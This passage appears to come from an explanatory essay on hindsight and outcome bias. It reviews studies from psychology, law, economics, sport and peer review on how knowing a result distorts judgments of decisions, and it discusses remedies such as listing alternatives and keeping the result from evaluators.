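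These beliefs do not always go together. Blank and Nestler, in *Perceiving events as both inevitable and unforeseeable in hindsight*, questioned 101 people about Leipzig's failed Olympic bid and found that the three measures differed sharply and were only weakly related. *Older and younger adults' hindsight bias after positive and negative outcomes* reports an even clearer split. After people learned a result, their memories of their forecasts moved 7.2 points towards it, as expected, but their ratings of how foreseeable and how inevitable it was fell by 12.6 and 8.5 points.

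A reviewer who decides that an accident had to happen has no reason yet to blame anyone, and might even excuse the people involved. To blame them, the reviewer would also have to believe that they could have foreseen the accident.

### How large the effect is

Christensen-Szalanski and Willham (1991), in *The hindsight bias*, combined 122 studies and found an average correlation of r = .17, where 0 would mean that knowing the result made no difference and 1 would mean that it completely determined the answer. Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues (2004), in *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias*, combined 95 studies, 12 of them unpublished, and found an average d of 0.39, with a margin of error of ±0.03. The two estimates are similar, since an r of .17 corresponds to a d of about 0.35 when the groups are of equal size.

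A d of 0.39 is modest. About 61% of the time, a randomly chosen person who knows the result will give it a higher probability than a randomly chosen person who does not. If knowing the result had no effect, the figure would be 50%. Both reviews also found unusually large effects for general knowledge questions, like the one about the Eiffel Tower. Guilbault and colleagues found smaller effects for case histories and real events, which are closer to what a reviewer judges.

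Christensen-Szalanski and Willham concluded that hindsight bias might be less worrying than psychologists had assumed. They estimated that the share of people who might make a different decision because of it was as low as zero and at most between 7% and 27%, depending on how familiar the task was and what people learned about the result.

The upper end of that range is high for a small average effect because many decisions depend on whether a risk exceeds a threshold. Doubling the odds raises an 8% risk to 15%. This reverses the verdict if a rule calls for action above 10%, but makes no difference if the threshold is 50%. These errors also nearly all go in the same direction, so unlike random errors, they do not cancel out when many people make them.

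How widely the bias applies is less certain than its average size. Rubin's *Preregistration and the Hindsight Bias* reports a 2026 study of 351 scientists presenting posters at conferences. Preregistration was unrelated to how expected the scientists said their results had been (r = −.01), although hindsight bias should make researchers who have not recorded their predictions in advance more likely to feel that they expected their findings all along. The team that ran the study concluded that psychologists had overestimated how generally hindsight bias applies. The test was indirect, though, and the scientists chose for themselves whether to preregister. Those who did may have been testing safer predictions.

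### Findings of negligence

Negligence cases are a natural place to look for the effect, because people who know about an accident must judge how likely it was beforehand. American courts often explain reasonable care with a formula from Judge Learned Hand. Someone should have taken a precaution if its cost, B, was less than the probability of the accident, P, multiplied by the loss the accident would cause, L. Here P is the probability as it stood before the accident.

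Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, based a case on the formula and presented it to 76 Stanford undergraduates in a half-hour recording with slides. In the case, the city of Duluth has a new drawbridge that is not used in winter. Debris caught under it could dam the river and cause a flood. An operator who could raise the bridge in time would cost $100,000 a year, and a flood would do about $1,000,000 of damage. Under the formula, the city should pay for the operator if the yearly chance of a flood is above 10%.

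Some students heard the evidence at a planning meeting and decided whether to hire an operator, while others heard the same witnesses at a trial. In the trial version, the city had decided against an operator, a barge had lodged under the bridge, and the river had flooded a bakery, whose owner was suing. The students at the trial had to judge the probability of a flood from what the city could have known when it decided.

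The evidence was open to argument. A meteorologist testified that the river had reached dangerous levels in five of the past 60 years, or about 8%, though it had never risen as high as the new bridge. A retired dock inspector thought that boats had broken loose four or five times in 40 years, but could not recall the occasions. At the planning meeting, 6 of 25 students (24%) voted to hire the operator, while at the trial 29 of 51 (57%) found that the city should have done so. The observed gap was 33 points. With so few students, the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from about 11 to 54 points, but even 11 would matter a good deal to a defendant.

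It is harder to show that the students' estimates of the odds caused their verdicts. Students at the trial gave higher probabilities overall. But those who held the city liable gave an average of 17.8%, close to the 15.9% given by students at the planning meeting who voted for the operator. Students who sided with the city averaged about 7% in both settings. Some students may have decided first whether to blame the city and then picked a probability above or below 10% to match. Kamin and Rachlinski consider this possibility but still think hindsight explains the verdicts. They also concede that a trial, unlike a planning meeting, is about assigning blame, and that this alone may have influenced people.

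Results from undergraduates may not hold for judges, and earlier evidence on whether professional training protects against hindsight bias was sparse and inconsistent. In a 2016 study, summarised in Palo Alto University's *Negligence Judgments by Judges Biased by Hindsight*, Aileen Oeberst and Ingke Goeckenjan gave 84 German judges a criminal case to read, either with or without the harm that followed. The judges rated how foreseeable that harm was and said whether the defendant had been negligent.

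The judges who knew about the harm considered it more foreseeable and found negligence more often. Oeberst and Goeckenjan ran a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of one variable's effect on another passes through a third, and found that the result affected the verdict through perceived foreseeability. This is the upper route in Baron and Hershey's diagram, from the result through the estimated odds to the rating.

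The judges were young, about 31 on average, with one to eight years of trial experience, so we can't tell from this study how senior judges would do. The finding also depended on the question, because the two groups did not differ when Oeberst and Goeckenjan asked how foreseeable it was that some kind of harm would follow. They suggest that judges who knew the outcome had that particular harm in mind, while the others had to guess what "harm" meant. If so, the comparison is uninformative. But hindsight may instead have made one specific chain of events seem more obvious without making the defendant's conduct seem more dangerous in general.

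Kamin and Rachlinski point out that hindsight bias in court would lead people to take too many precautions. The usual economic defence of negligence law is that people who must pay for careless accidents will take the right amount of care. That argument holds even if some verdicts are mistaken, as long as the mistakes are random. But if courts regularly overestimate how likely accidents were, people who might be sued will spend more on precautions than the precautions are worth.

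### The London Olympics

 

In *Looking back on the London Olympics*, Blank, Diedenhofen and Musch (2015) studied the International Olympic Committee's 2005 choice of London to host the 2012 Games, a decision that most people thought had turned out well. About two weeks after the Games closed, 282 people in Britain and Germany rated, on scales from 1 to 4, how successful the Games had been, how foreseeable their success was, and how good the committee's decision had been.

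Blank and colleagues wanted to know whether the Games' success improved ratings of the decision directly, or by making people feel that success had been foreseeable.

| | British sample | German sample |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating of the Games | 3.42 | 3.15 |
| Average rating of the decision | 3.09 | 2.60 |
| Higher rating of the decision per extra point of success | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Higher rating of the decision per extra point of foreseeability | 0.15 | 0.23 |
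| Part of the effect of success that passed through foreseeability | 0.04 (may be chance) | 0.03 (may be chance) |

People rated the decision higher when they thought the Games a greater success, and also when they found a good result more foreseeable. Each effect held when the other judgment was held constant, and perceived success had the larger effect in both countries. Blank and colleagues do not think this refutes Baron and Hershey's diagram, and they expect the indirect route to matter in some cases but not in others.

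Their evidence is weaker than an experiment's. Everyone had seen the same Games, so the study compares people with different opinions of them, and someone fond of London may have praised both the Games and the decision. No group made its estimates before the Games. The study therefore shows that people who felt the result was more foreseeable tended to give better ratings, but not that hindsight had strengthened that feeling.

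The wording of the questions is a further difficulty because, as Blank and colleagues point out, "decision" can mean the process of deciding or the whole event, including how it ended. People say it was "a good decision to have the fish" when the fish was delicious, without meaning to praise their reasoning. Three of Blank and colleagues' four questions asked about the process, such as whether the committee had been fair and had considered all the relevant information. Answers to these were closely correlated with each other, but somewhat less so with answers to the fourth, which asked whether it was a good decision overall. In experiments that ask only about "the decision", some of the measured outcome bias may come from people judging the event rather than the process.

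Pezzo (2018), a conference poster, also found that the effect of results on ratings of decisions was not explained by how foreseeable the results seemed. It suggested that the German judges were different because a negligence case after a murder raises the question of guilt more than choosing a host city does, or passing a gun law, as in one of Pezzo's own studies. The legal test probably matters as well. A German court cannot find negligence unless the harm was foreseeable, so anything that makes harm look more foreseeable directly affects the verdict, whereas nobody had told the people rating London's selection that foreseeability should count.

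## When a result is fair evidence about a decision

In Baron and Hershey's study of a bypass operation, and later in Aiyer and colleagues', the raters knew everything relevant that the decision maker knew. Evaluators outside a laboratory seldom do. A hospital board, for example, reads the chart but has never met the patient, so it would lose evidence about the decision if it ignored the result.

Baron and Hershey accept that someone who knows only that a space shuttle accident happened can reasonably start by assuming that somebody decided badly. They make a similar allowance for an earlier experiment, in which nurses read about a colleague who had left a patient's bed rail down. The nurses thought a fall had been more likely, and the colleague more responsible, if the patient fell out of bed. This could be hindsight bias, but it could also be a reasonable inference, because the nurses did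 not know whether the patient had been alert or restless, and the colleague may have known. A fall makes it more likely that the patient was restless, and leaving the rail down for a restless patient is a worse decision.

The case for using results is even stronger when decision makers have a reason to mislead their evaluators. A physician writes the notes that a reviewer will read, and a fund manager writes the letter explaining the year's losses. If careful and careless people write equally convincing accounts, the evaluator can't use those accounts to tell them apart, and has more reason to look at results such as deaths or losses, which are harder to hide.

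### How much one result should count

Suppose that good decisions succeed 70% of the time, poor ones succeed 40% of the time, and half of all decisions are good. An evaluator who can see only the results of 100 such decisions faces this mixture:

| | Succeeded | Failed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good decisions | 35 | 15 | 50 |
| Poor decisions | 20 | 30 | 50 |
| Total | 55 | 45 | 100 |

Of the 55 successes, 35 came from good decisions, so one success raises the chance that a decision was good from 50% to about 64%. One failure lowers it to 15 in 45, or about 33%. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the same figures:

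```
P(good | success) = (0.5 × 0.7) / (0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.4) = 0.35 / 0.55 ≈ 0.64
P(good | failure) = (0.5 × 0.3) / (0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 0.15 / 0.45 ≈ 0.33
```

An evaluator who praised every success and blamed every failure would be wrong in 35 of 100 cases. That is better than tossing a coin, but a third of the people blamed would have made good decisions.

A longer record is much better evidence. Each success multiplies the odds that the decisions were good by 0.7/0.4, or 1.75, and each failure halves them. If someone's decisions are either all good or all poor, seven successes in ten raise the chance that they are good from 50% to 86%, while four in ten lower it to 13%. This assumes that each result depends on separate luck, so ten investments that all rose in the same boom should count as closer to one success than to ten.

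The calculation also depends on how realistically the evaluator judges the role of luck. Suppose someone believes that good decisions succeed 90% of the time and poor ones only 20%. If they start with a 50% estimate that the decision was good, they will raise it to 82% after a success and lower it to 11% after a failure. *Chance Neglect in Performance Judgments* (Hong and Henrich, 2026) reports experiments in which people systematically underestimated the part chance plays in performance. Such people are right to use the result when they can't see the decision, but they give it too much weight.

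### When the result adds nothing

Now let the evaluator look into the decision before hearing how it turned out. The more certain the evaluator already is about its quality, the less the result should matter:

| Chance that the decision was good, before the result | After a success | After a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 64% | 33% |
| 90% | 94% | 82% |
| 99% | 99.4% | 98% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% |

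In the bottom row, the evaluator has seen everything relevant to the odds and knows that the decision was good. A failure is then just bad luck. In symbols, with Q for the quality of the decision, R for its result and I for the information the evaluator has seen, the result adds nothing when

```
P(Q | I, R) = P(Q | I)
```

For someone who already has the information I, learning the result R does not change the probability of Q, the quality of the decision. Statisticians say that quality and result are independent given the information, written Q ⊥ R | I. Good decisions still succeed more often than poor ones, but this evaluator does not need the result to tell them apart.

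Having all the facts is not always enough to meet the condition. A chess spectator sees the same board as the player, but one who can't calculate the position doesn't know what it implies about the odds. That spectator may reasonably take a lost game as a sign that an earlier move was poor.

A result can also inform the next decision even when it should not affect the rating of the last one. If nobody knows how dangerous a new operation is, each death is evidence about the risk, and surgeons should take it into account from then on, but it is not a reason to think less of the surgeon who operated first.

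### Paying people for luck

Economists face the same problem when they ask what a contract should reward. An employer (the "principal") often can't see how hard a worker (the "agent") is trying, and so pays partly by results. Under the informativeness principle, which goes back to a 1979 paper by Bengt Holmström, pay should depend on a piece of information only if it adds to what the principal can learn about the agent's action from other information.

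Yashiki (2025), in *Overrewarding Luck and Lucky Streak*, gives a version in symbols. The principal sees a result, which is 1 for success and 0 for failure, and also a signal j, such as a supervisor's report. Let p₁ⱼ(a) be the probability of success together with signal j when the agent takes action a, let p₀ⱼ(a) be the same for failure, and let p′ be the rate at which each probability changes as the agent works harder. Once the principal has seen signal j, the result should not affect pay if

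```
p′₀ⱼ(a) / p₀ⱼ(a) = p′₁ⱼ(a) / p₁ⱼ(a)
```

If harder work would change the probabilities of success and failure by the same percentage, success is no better a sign of hard work than failure is. Paying for success would then only make the agent's income riskier, and most people want higher average pay in return for accepting that risk.

Brownback and Kuhn (2019), in *Understanding Outcome Bias*, built a game in which the result gives no further information about the agent's decision. A die roll decided whether the principal won 6 dollars. The principal started with one winning number out of six, and the agent could buy the principal up to four more at 50 cents each. An agent who bought two numbers gave the principal a 3-in-6 chance of winning. The principal always saw how many numbers the agent had bought and could then punish the agent by taking away up to 4 dollars, paying 25 cents for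 each dollar taken.

Principals who saw the die before deciding took 67 cents less from the agent after a win than after a loss, for the same number of purchases. Each extra number the agent bought reduced the deduction by 36 cents, so a lucky roll was worth nearly two purchases. For other principals, who had to decide before seeing the die, each purchase reduced the deduction by 57 cents. This suggests that knowing the result makes people less attentive to effort, but the evidence is weak. Each group had only 33 principals, and a difference this large would arise by chance about 8% of the time if there were no real effect. Brownback and Kuhn write in their introduction that punishment became twice as responsive to effort when the result was hidden, but their estimate is an increase of 58%.

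Principals who lose may punish more harshly because they are disappointed and poorer than the agent. To test this, Brownback and Kuhn asked 99 people online, who had no money at stake in the die roll, to set the punishments. These people also punished agents less after a win, by 28 cents, compared with 20 cents less for each number the agent had bought.

Another 100 people saw one round and guessed how many numbers that agent had bought on average over all 13 rounds, earning a dollar if their guess was close. They guessed 0.16 higher when the die roll was favorable. A win would be fair evidence of the agent's effort if the purchases were hidden, but these people had already seen them, so they seem to have counted the same evidence twice.

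The game also shows a weakness in the case for relying on results, because decision makers with a reason to mislead can choose which results to show as well as which explanations to give. When agents could decide whether the principal saw the die before punishing them, they showed 85% of wins and 46% of losses. When showing a win cost 25 cents, 64% paid. Principals did little to protect themselves. Given the choice, about 90% looked at the die if it was free, and 30% paid to look.

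Misplaced punishment led to worse decisions in the next round. Each dollar taken from agents who had bought all four numbers led them to buy an average of 0.19 fewer, whereas each dollar taken from those who had bought fewer than four led them to buy 0.12 more.

Agents who expect to be judged by luck may even choose the worse option on purpose. Loewenfeld predicts this from a simple model, for cases where the worse option usually pays more than the better one. That sounds impossible, but an invented example with one die shows how it can happen:

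| Die roll | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Option A pays | $11 | $21 | $31 | $41 | $51 | $61 |
| Option B pays | $20 | $30 | $40 | $50 | $60 | $10 |

Option A is better because its six equally likely prizes are option B's prizes plus a dollar each. But option B pays more on five of the six possible die rolls. A principal who compares the two after the roll will usually wish the agent had picked B, and an agent who wants a bonus will learn to pick it.

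### Luck in professional sport

Researchers looking for outcome bias outside the laboratory need results decided by luck and evaluators who could have known that. Professional sport offers both, with detailed records. Lefgren, Platt and Price (2015), in *Sticking with What (Barely) Worked*, studied when coaches in the NBA, the American professional basketball league, change their strategy. In Behavioral Scientist's *The Blame Game*, Price reports that across more than 20,000 games, coaches were 17% more likely to change their starting line-up after a close loss than after a close win. Yet teams that lost by one point had won almost the same share of their previous five games as teams that won by one point, and went on to win almost the same share of their next five, so a one-point loss is hardly stronger evidence of a weak team than a one-point win.

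Coaches also reacted to their opponents' luck with free throws, which a player takes unopposed after a foul. If the opponents scored 80% of them instead of 70%, the coach was about half a percentage point more likely to change the starters. No team regularly faces worse free-throw shooting than others, as some would if their coaches told players to foul poor shooters. Betting markets could not predict this luck either.

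Hidden information is a weak justification here, because coaches are judging their own line-ups and already know why they chose them. A better one is that owners fire coaches who lose, so a coach may want to be seen doing something, even if this hurts the team. The changes lead to about one extra loss per team each season, according to BYU News, from the researchers' university. Meier, Flepp and Franck (2023), in *Replication*, confirmed the NBA finding and extended it to women's professional basketball, college basketball and American football, though the bias had weakened over time in some cases.

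In football (soccer), a few centimetres can separate a goal from a miss. Gauriot and Page (2019), in *Fooled by Performance Randomness*, compared shots that went in off the goalposts with shots from similar places that hit the posts and stayed out. They had data on more than 13,000 shots against the post or crossbar (a figure they gave in The Conversation), and found that evaluators gave players too much credit for the lucky goals. *Skin Tone Penalties* (Woo-Mora and Kamel, 2026) used over 76,000 shots from seven European leagues and found that narrowly scoring instead of narrowly missing raised a player's match rating by 0.57 standard deviations, a little over half the typical spread in ratings.

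Everyone in the stadium can see such a shot, so raters can infer little more from whether it went in. Some of the effect could fairly be defended on the grounds that a match rating measures what a player contributed, and a goal is a contribution even if it was lucky. But this does not explain why the same narrow goal raised ratings by 0.81 standard deviations for light-skinned players and 0.45 for dark-skinned ones. An algorithm calculated these ratings from match statistics, and journalists' ratings showed a nearly identical pattern.

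This defence is weaker when choosing a team for the next match, because the aim is no longer to reward past contributions. Yashiki examined 15,703 balls that major league baseball players hit to within 20 feet of the outfield wall, of which 8,449 were home runs and 7,254 were caught. The two groups of batters had almost the same batting average earlier in the season (.256 and .257), but those who hit home runs were about five percentage points more likely to start the next game, and the advantage lasted for at least ten games.

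Twenty feet is a wide margin, so some of the home runs were probably hit harder than the catches, and a manager might reasonably give that a little weight. But the average batter had already batted about 200 times that season, so one more hit should hardly matter. Experienced managers showed less bias. They may know their players better, which would put them further down the table of beliefs, where a result should change beliefs less.

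A football club's owners know less about their manager's decisions than a baseball manager knows about a batter. *For What It's Worth* (van Ours, 2025) studied 264 mid-season changes of manager in Europe's five main leagues. To separate performance from luck, it used expected goals, an estimate of how many goals average players would score from the same shots. In all five leagues, among clubs with similar expected goals, those with poor results in their last three matches were more likely to replace their manager. The quality of play in those matches had a clear separate effect only in Germany.

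Some of this could be excusable, because expected goals leave out how good the particular shooters are, and a run of poor results may reveal something that the statistic misses. But van Ours suggests that directors may be trying to avoid blame. Supporters and journalists judge a club by its results, so directors who keep a losing manager will be criticised if the team goes on losing. If they appoint someone new and results improve, people will think the decision was wise.

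Clubs usually did better after replacing a manager whose recent results were no better than the team's play deserved. They gained 0.24 to 0.42 points per match, depending on the league. Van Ours attributes the gain to luck returning to normal. The calculation covers only clubs that changed managers, so it can't prove this by itself, but an earlier study that van Ours cites found that teams recover from bad luck whether or not they replace the manager.

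### Investors, boards and peer reviewers

Investors have a better excuse than coaches for judging by results, since they rarely see how a fund manager picks shares. Sirri and Tufano, in *Costly Search and Mutual Fund Flows* (1998), found that American investors put disproportionately more money into the funds that had done best the year before. Past returns are legitimate evidence for someone who has little else, but they can be very weak. Suppose that skilled managers beat the market in 55% of years and unskilled ones in 50%, and that half of all managers are skilled. One good year raises the chance that a manager is skilled from 50% to just 52%. After 20 years, 11 of them good, the chance is still below 53%. With figures like these, last year's returns give an investor almost no reason to move money.

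Company boards know more than investors do. Brownback and Kuhn cite Bertrand and Mullainathan (2001), who found that boards were more likely to punish competent chief executives who had bad luck in the market than incompetent ones who had good luck. A board can follow the market as easily as the executive can, so it doesn't need to guess how much of the loss was due to luck. It may not know how well the executive had prepared for a shock, and a bad result could be fair evidence about that. In that case, the board should compare the company with rivals that suffered the same shock.

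Scientific journals ask reviewers to judge how well researchers carried out a study, and reviewers usually know what the study found. Emerson and colleagues, in *Testing for the Presence of Positive-Outcome Bias in Peer Review* (2010), sent more than 200 reviewers for two orthopaedic journals one of two versions of an invented paper. The methods sections were identical, but in one version a treatment worked better than the alternative and in the other there was no difference. Reviewers recommended publication for 97.3% of the positive versions and 80.0% of the no-difference versions. On average, they scored the methods 8.24 out of 10 in the positive version and 7.53 in the other.

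A journal may have good reasons to prefer a paper that reports an effective treatment, so the recommendations alone don't prove a bias. The scores for methods are harder to justify. Reviewers can't watch a study being done, and sloppy measurement can hide a real difference, so a finding of no difference might justify some suspicion. But so might a positive finding, because researchers can get one by reporting their results selectively. Emerson and colleagues had planted the same errors in both versions of the paper, and neither suspicion explains why reviewers found about twice as many of them in the version where the treatment had made no difference.

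## What reduces the pull of a known result

An evaluator who already knows everything relevant about a decision should ignore how it turned out, so the simplest remedy is to ask them to. When Fischhoff told his students to disregard the outcome, their estimates moved by less than two points. Researchers have since tried stronger measures, and the ones that help mostly change what evaluators see or what they have to write down.

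### Warnings, rewards and practice

Gordon (2014), in *Coping with Hindsight Bias in the Field*, surveys about four decades of attempts to reduce hindsight bias. Researchers have explained the bias to people in detail, urged them to try harder, paid them for accurate answers and told them they would have to account for their performance. They have also shown people their errors and let them try again, and had small groups discuss a case until everyone agreed. None of this reduced the bias. Effort and money help when people are careless, but hindsight bias occurs because people who know the outcome have already linked the facts into a story. Gordon compares the bias to an optical illusion, which doesn't go away when people learn that it is one.

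Choosing expert evaluators doesn't reliably reduce the pull of a known result either. Christensen-Szalanski and Willham found less hindsight bias among people who knew the subject. But according to Roese and Vohs, Guilbault and colleagues found no such relation when they included more studies and defined expertise more strictly.

Courts rely heavily on instructions, so Kamin and Rachlinski tested one in their drawbridge case. Some of the students at the trial heard the judge warn that hindsight is always 20/20 and ask them to think of all the ways events might have gone differently. The defence lawyer also asked them to imagine that no flood had come and that the city had paid for an operator "who would sit in a booth every hour of every day".

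| Setting | Students who thought the city should hire, or should have hired, the operator |
|---|---|
| Planning meeting | 6 of 25 (24%) |
| Ordinary trial | 15 of 26 (58%) |
| Trial with the warning | 14 of 25 (56%) |

The warning made almost no difference. But the groups were so small that the experiment could have missed a reduction of more than 20 points. The result is believable because it agrees with earlier studies.

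Instructions may work better against outcome bias. Gordon describes a mock trial from 2002 in which Clarkson, Emby and Watt asked jurors to judge an auditor who had failed to foresee a client's collapse. Telling jurors it was unfair to judge by the result reduced the bias. Telling them what a finding of negligence would do to the auditor's career and finances almost eliminated it, though probably by adding a second bias in the auditor's favour. A lawyer for an injured patient could use the same tactic, and jurors would have more sympathy for the patient than for an auditor.

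The difference makes some sense. Whether a result should count is partly a matter of principle, and an instruction can change people's principles, but it can't restore their view of the odds from before they knew the result. People who say that results shouldn't count also use them, though, so their principles don't fully determine their judgments.

### Listing other results

Having people write down how things could have turned out differently has the best record of reducing hindsight bias. Explaining a different result reminds them of facts that don't fit the known one. Roese and Vohs describe a 1988 experiment by Arkes and colleagues in which clinicians read about a patient's symptoms, considered diagnoses such as alcohol withdrawal, brain injury and Alzheimer's disease, and then learned which was correct. Clinicians who had to give a reason each diagnosis might be true showed less hindsight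 bias than those who did not, though they still showed some.

Putting thoughts in writing seems to help. Kamin and Rachlinski suspect that their warning failed because students only had to think about other possibilities, whereas people in the successful experiments had to state reasons or list facts. They suggest a verdict form on which jurors would have to write out the alternatives.

Listing many ways an event could have turned out differently can produce more hindsight bias than listing none. In *When Debiasing Backfires*, Sanna, Schwarz and Stocker (2002) asked people for either two or ten thoughts about how an event might have turned out otherwise. Those who listed two showed no clear hindsight bias. Listing ten was hard and increased the bias, presumably because people took the difficulty as a sign that few other outcomes were possible. In *Debiasing the hindsight bias*, people listed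 4 or 12 thoughts about a college football game or the American presidential election of 2000. Listing 12 again increased the bias, except among people who attributed the difficulty to their own lack of knowledge. Roese and Vohs recommend stopping at two or three.

The kind of alternative on the list also matters. Thinking that a tennis player could have won makes her defeat look less certain. But thinking that she would have won if she had trained harder also explains why she lost, and Roese and Vohs report that such explanations strengthen hindsight bias. This is a problem for accident reviews, which mainly produce explanations like this. A reviewer who writes that the patient would have recovered if the trainee had ordered a scan has named an alternative, but has also made the harm look like the natural consequence of one omission.

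Listing alternatives may not work on everyone. Anderson and colleagues (1997) tried it on professional judges who were evaluating an auditor, and it had no effect. The auditor had misjudged a company's prospects, and the firm that bought the company was suing. The researchers also asked judges to list everyone who would have suffered if the auditor had made the opposite mistake. According to Gordon, this removed the outcome bias entirely. It reminds judges that the auditor had two possible mistakes to avoid, and that the lawsuit concerns only one. The same question would be easy to ask about the bypass operation, where the alternative was ten more years of chest pain, but Gordon knew of no test outside auditing.

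### Going back to what the decision maker saw

Evaluators can also work from the material the decision maker had at the time. In two studies that Gordon cites, people made predictions, learned the results and then tried to recall their predictions. Those who could consult the notes they had made while predicting showed less hindsight bias. The notes may simply have reminded them of their answers, so a physician's notes might not help a reviewer who never made a prediction.

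A longer case file does not necessarily reduce hindsight bias. Pennington (1981) found more of it when people read a longer description of an event, probably because they had more facts to fit to the ending. Gordon expects documents written before the result to be less affected by hindsight than interviews held afterwards, when the witnesses also know what happened.

Disguising a past case can keep people from being influenced by its known result. Many Israelis blame their intelligence services for failing to foresee the Egyptian and Syrian attack of October 1973. Colleagues of Gordon's who served in the Israeli Intelligence Corps described an exercise that gives trainee officers reports very like those available before that war, altered just enough to hide their origin. The trainees estimate how likely an attack is and, according to these colleagues, fail to predict it year after year. The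 account is second-hand, and trainees may be worse at the job than the officers of 1973 were. But the exercise is a better test of what was foreseeable than asking people who know about the war to imagine that they don't.

Records of similar cases might also help. A reviewer who has to begin with the 8% death rate for bypass operations has an estimate of the risk that one patient's death can't easily change. Gordon adapted this idea from a method that Kahneman and Tversky designed for forecasts. It is still a proposal, and would work only where there are enough similar cases to count.

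### Intentions, comparisons and outside causes

Those remedies mostly target the odds, while others target the rating itself. In *Overcoming the outcome bias*, Sezer, Zhang and colleagues (2016) studied cases in which one person acts fairly and things go badly, while another acts selfishly and things go well. The researchers expected that people who saw the two side by side would focus more on intentions.

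The comparison had the opposite effect, and people who evaluated both together gave more weight to results than people who evaluated only one. The difference appeared in how they rewarded and punished, how much they valued dealing with the same person again, and how they recommended dividing funds between investment managers. In the last of the five experiments, drawing attention to intentions before people learned the results helped those making comparisons overcome the bias. Results may be easier to compare than motives, so people may need to have the motives clearly in mind first.

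Comparison probably reduced outcome bias among Baron and Hershey's students, who rated the same decision once with a good result and once with a bad one. Only the result differed, so anyone who changed the rating had to do it knowingly. A manager comparing two employees almost never has such a matched pair. The employees made different decisions, and their results are the easiest thing to compare, so the comparison can increase the bias.

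Other papers by one of the study's authors, Francesca Gino, have come under suspicion of data falsification. On Many Co-Authors, a site where Gino's collaborators report where their data came from, the study's other three authors state that she was not involved in collecting data for any of its experiments.

Savani and King (2015), in *Perceiving outcomes as determined by external forces*, started from the idea that people forget how much of a result comes from outside the decision maker's control. In one experiment, people who thought of someone's experiences as a series of events rather than as actions or choices showed less outcome bias when judging a medical decision. In two more, people who had first recalled past events showed less bias than those who had recalled past actions and choices. One of these experiments was about a risky decision and the other about an ethical question.

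A hospital could apply the idea by writing "a clot formed in the lung", which leaves more room for chance than "the trainee missed a clot". But the trainee did miss something, and language that plays down choices could lead reviewers to overlook real errors. A smaller gap between ratings after good and bad results doesn't prove that the ratings are more accurate, because they could all be too lenient.

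### Groups that never saw a result

To find out how people would rate a decision without knowing its result, a study needs a foresight group, which judges the case before learning the outcome. The drawbridge experiment had one, and that group's 24% is the reason to think the trial verdicts were too harsh rather than the planners too relaxed.

At a clinicopathologic conference, physicians work through a difficult case and then hear the correct diagnosis. Dawson and colleagues (1988) compared physicians who estimated the probability of that diagnosis with and without knowing that it was right. In *Hindsight*, Collins reproduces a summary of the results for four groups, sorted by the physicians' experience and the difficulty of the case. In three of the groups, physicians who knew the answer rated it about 12 percentage points more likely, on average, than those who did not. They therefore thought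 the case was easier than it was and had less reason to think they could learn from it. The most senior physicians did not show this effect on the hardest cases, because they recognised that they would probably have missed a disease so rare or so unusual in its symptoms.

Police searches are a useful test because a search's legality doesn't depend on what it turns up. Casper, Benedict and Perry (1989) gave students and adults called for jury service a case in which the plaintiff said a search was illegal. Both groups were more sympathetic to the plaintiff when the police had found nothing than when they had found damning evidence.

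Professional judges were better at setting aside a known result. In a 2011 study that Gordon describes, Rachlinski, Guthrie and Wistrich asked judges whether the police had "probable cause", meaning good enough grounds to expect evidence of a crime. Judges ruled much the same way whether or not they knew what the search had found. Those who knew still gave a higher probability that the search would succeed, so they had hindsight bias about the odds but kept it out of their rulings. Judges often decide on search warrants before anyone has searched. Gordon suggests that they learn rules of thumb then, such as how far to trust an officer who vaguely reports a smell of drugs, and apply the same rules when they judge a search afterwards. If so, practice at judging beforehand may help more than practice at judging in hindsight.

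An organisation can get some of this benefit by collecting ratings before the result arrives. Brownback and Kuhn's die game gave weak evidence that this makes people pay more attention to effort. The evaluator should write the rating down, because people later remember their own forecasts as closer to what happened than they were.

### Keeping the result from the evaluator

Often the result is known long before anyone reviews the decision, and then the only way to get a rating in foresight is to hide the result from the reviewers. In law, a bifurcated trial does this by hiding the harm from jurors at first. They hear what the defendant knew and did and what the normal standards were, then decide whether the defendant was careless. They hear about the harm only if they find that the defendant was. Legal scholars have proposed this for medical malpractice, for police searches, and for patents,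 where a court must decide whether an invention was obvious before somebody made it.

Courts commonly try liability separately from damages, but in 1995 Kamin and Rachlinski called splitting a trial to hide the result unprecedented. Gordon reports that defendants do somewhat better in split trials of any kind. Courts don't choose at random which trials to split, so this alone is weak evidence that splitting helps defendants, but experiments also suggest that it does.

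The Jury Expert points out that even in a bifurcated trial, jurors know something went wrong, because otherwise there would be no trial. Gordon cites some evidence that such general knowledge biases people less than the details do. Jolls, Sunstein and Thaler (1998) proposed hiding the defendant's choice as well. In a lawsuit over the bypass operation, jurors would hear about the risks of operating and of not operating, and would have to say which was reasonable without knowing which the physician had chosen. They could still guess that the patient had come to harm, but the guess wouldn't count against either option. This works only when the decision was a choice between a few clear options, each of which carried a risk.

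A known result can also influence jurors through the lawyers who prepare the evidence, and this is harder to prevent. The lawyers know the result, and knowing it changes which facts seem relevant, as it did for Fischhoff's students reading about the Gurkhas. Jurors who don't know the result may therefore still receive evidence selected by someone who does.

Courts could sometimes avoid both problems in medical cases. Roese and Vohs describe a malpractice suit over a tumour that a physician missed on an X-ray. A second physician, who has seen the tumour clearly on a later image, testifies that it should have been visible on the earlier one. The court could instead have several radiologists read the earlier X-ray among a batch of ordinary ones. They would not know that it had led to a lawsuit, and they would see the whole image rather than parts someone had selected.

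### What blinding costs

Hiding the result from evaluators also hides any legitimate evidence it provides about the quality of the decision. *Hindsight Evidence*, an article in the *Columbia Law Review*, criticises courts for not systematically considering whether a result is such evidence.

The earlier example, in which good decisions succeed 70% of the time and poor ones 40%, shows roughly how large the loss is. The table compares three evaluators who must call each decision good or poor. One doesn't know the result, one gives it its proper weight, and one calls every success good and every failure poor.

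| Chance that the decision was good, before the result | Correct verdicts per 100, blind | Result given its proper weight | Verdict simply follows the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50 | 65 | 65 |
| 60% | 60 | 66 | 66 |
| 70% | 70 | 70 | 67 |
| 90% | 90 | 90 | 69 |

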